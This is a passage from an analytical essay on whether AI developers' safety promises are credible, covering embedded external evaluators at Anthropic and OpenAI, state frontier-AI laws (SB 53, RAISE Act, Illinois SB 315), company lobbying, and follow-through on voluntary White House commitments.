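| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people; the first assessment took eleven weeks | Six people for four months | Six weeks, with staff whom OpenAI approves |
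| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Limits on publication | Redactions but no veto | Redactions, and restrictions on using what employees say | Redactions, and no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluators may disclose about the limits | Whether they think a redaction is justified | How redactions and unconfirmed statements affect their conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how that affected their conclusions |

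OpenAI can also ask the evaluators to delay publication. It cannot demand redactions from Apollo simply because a finding is unfavourable. This protection is useful, but an unfavourable finding may well rest on confidential evidence that OpenAI is allowed to remove.

If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Outsiders would then know that an employee had said something relevant and that OpenAI would not confirm it. That is stronger evidence than silence, which normally proves little when outsiders don't know whether a company has anything to report. The statement could still have been mistaken, or a trade secret, so a single refusal would prove nothing, but many would look suspicious.

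The ban on publishing results about internal models is a more serious gap, because outsiders are least able to investigate the dangers of those models themselves. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can press OpenAI to act, but the public won't see the complete findings.

Altman has not yet kept his pledge. Transluce, which is taking no payment from OpenAI, wrote that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz noticed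 that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and worried that the company was retreating from it. But he gave OpenAI credit for inviting credible evaluators without being forced to. Transluce expects broader access in a second assessment in early 2027, which will be a fairer time to judge.

### Can an audit become a badge?

In September, before Anthropic published its terms with METR, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check because it had too few staff, was too close to the people it would be checking, and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its employees had strong social ties to staff at AI companies, and that it worked in a research centre that also hosted some of those staff. Accountants would normally have to withdraw from an audit if they had lived with or dated the people under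 audit.

On this view, embedding METR could be worse than doing nothing, because it might make real oversight seem unnecessary. Anthropic had reason to want a good safety record that autumn. IT之家 reported that it was preparing to sell shares to the public and that its investor presentation covered its safety measures at length.

METR's November reports partly weaken the charge that it would be too friendly to Anthropic. In them, METR questioned Anthropic's judgement about the warning threshold and told readers that most of the best evidence was missing. But METR still lacks authority. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but unlike a bank with its examiners, Anthropic can stop working with METR.

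Keeping evaluators after they have criticised the company is stronger evidence of sincerity than inviting them. An insincere developer might accept an audit for the publicity, expecting to end it if the findings were bad. If Anthropic keeps METR's access as wide as before, despite more reports like those of November, publicity will become a less plausible explanation.

A good audit also requires more than access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, who considers evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important as well. Repeatable tests would let a second team check the first team's work, which matters most when the first team has friends among the developer's staff. Transluce wrote that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public transparency and oversight.

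### Three state laws

A law can require a company to accept scrutiny after the company no longer wants it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws covering developers of the most capable models.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employee whistleblowers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

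SB 53 also forbids these companies to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they are following their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A court applying this rule would have to consider something close to sincerity, and could demand internal documents. Without such a rule, a company's assurances about its safety are close to *cheap talk*, meaning statements it can make about as easily whether or not they are true.

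New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and imposes similar duties. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Companies subject to the law must be audited even if they no longer want to be.

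These duties tie a company's hands in Quek's sense but, as with the escrow that Patell and Guest suggest, the penalty has to exceed the gain from breaking the promise. A $1 million fine is less than one day's revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. That fine alone is unlikely to stop a company from hiding an incident to save a profitable product. Bad publicity, lawsuits and angry customers may cost far more, so the laws probably work mainly by making violations harder to keep secret.

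Obeying a law that binds every developer is weak evidence of sincerity. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 98% of sincere developers and 95% of insincere ones comply. An observer who starts with a 50% estimate that a developer is sincere should raise it to about 51% if the developer complies and lower it to about 29% if it violates the law.

### What lobbying reveals

A company's position on a bill is stronger evidence of sincerity if taken before the bill passes, when it may still affect the outcome. California's SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, would have required yearly outside audits. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such regulation should be left to the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments and got several, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Newsom vetoed the bill.

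A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it. OpenAI had urged Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they met comparable federal or European ones. Anthropic's record fits its public statements better than outright opposition would have. But it gave up less than it might seem, because SB 53 mostly required things that Anthropic already did. OpenAI's position doesn't prove that it was insincere, since a company can honestly prefer one national rule to fifty different state rules.

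Public endorsements can also differ from what a company asks for in private. On 16 October 2026, the day after Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The leaked bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws.

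Companies could more easily choose lenient evaluators if evaluators didn't need licences, and an imminent catastrophe is very hard to prove in advance. These weaknesses in the bill fit poorly with Amodei's public call for mandatory safety tests. But they don't show that he privately opposed such tests, because a company that wanted no regulation would be unlikely to draft a bill that let the government block a model. Anthropic may have thought only a modest bill could pass. It may also have hoped to replace a stricter one. Outsiders can't judge its motives without knowing what it expected Congress to do if it hadn't drafted the bill.

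The clause on state laws raises a more direct question about Anthropic's sincerity, because the company had endorsed one of the most important of those laws. Anthropic replied that the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. That could be true of a draft, but the next version will be better evidence than the reply, particularly if it keeps the state duties that are stricter than the federal ones.

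### Did developers keep their earlier promises?

Before these laws, governments relied mostly on voluntary promises. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made commitments to the White House that included outside testing and protecting their models' weights from theft. Brundage thought the commitments had not made the companies credible, and cited the public's continuing distrust.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on what the companies had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On model weight security, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

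Like the Foundation Model Transparency Index, this study measured disclosure, so a company with excellent security could have scored badly because it kept the details secret to prevent theft. The scores therefore show only that the public couldn't tell whether most companies had kept their promise about security. An auditor could inspect the security in confidence and report whether it was adequate.

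In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI, over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. The company's leaders may have meant the promise when they made it and then found other uses for scarce chips. But the promise set no yearly minimum and gave nobody outside the company the right to check, so for ten months OpenAI could take credit for it without showing that the team was getting the computing power. An embedded evaluator with access to the computing records could have reported the shortfall without publishing any code.
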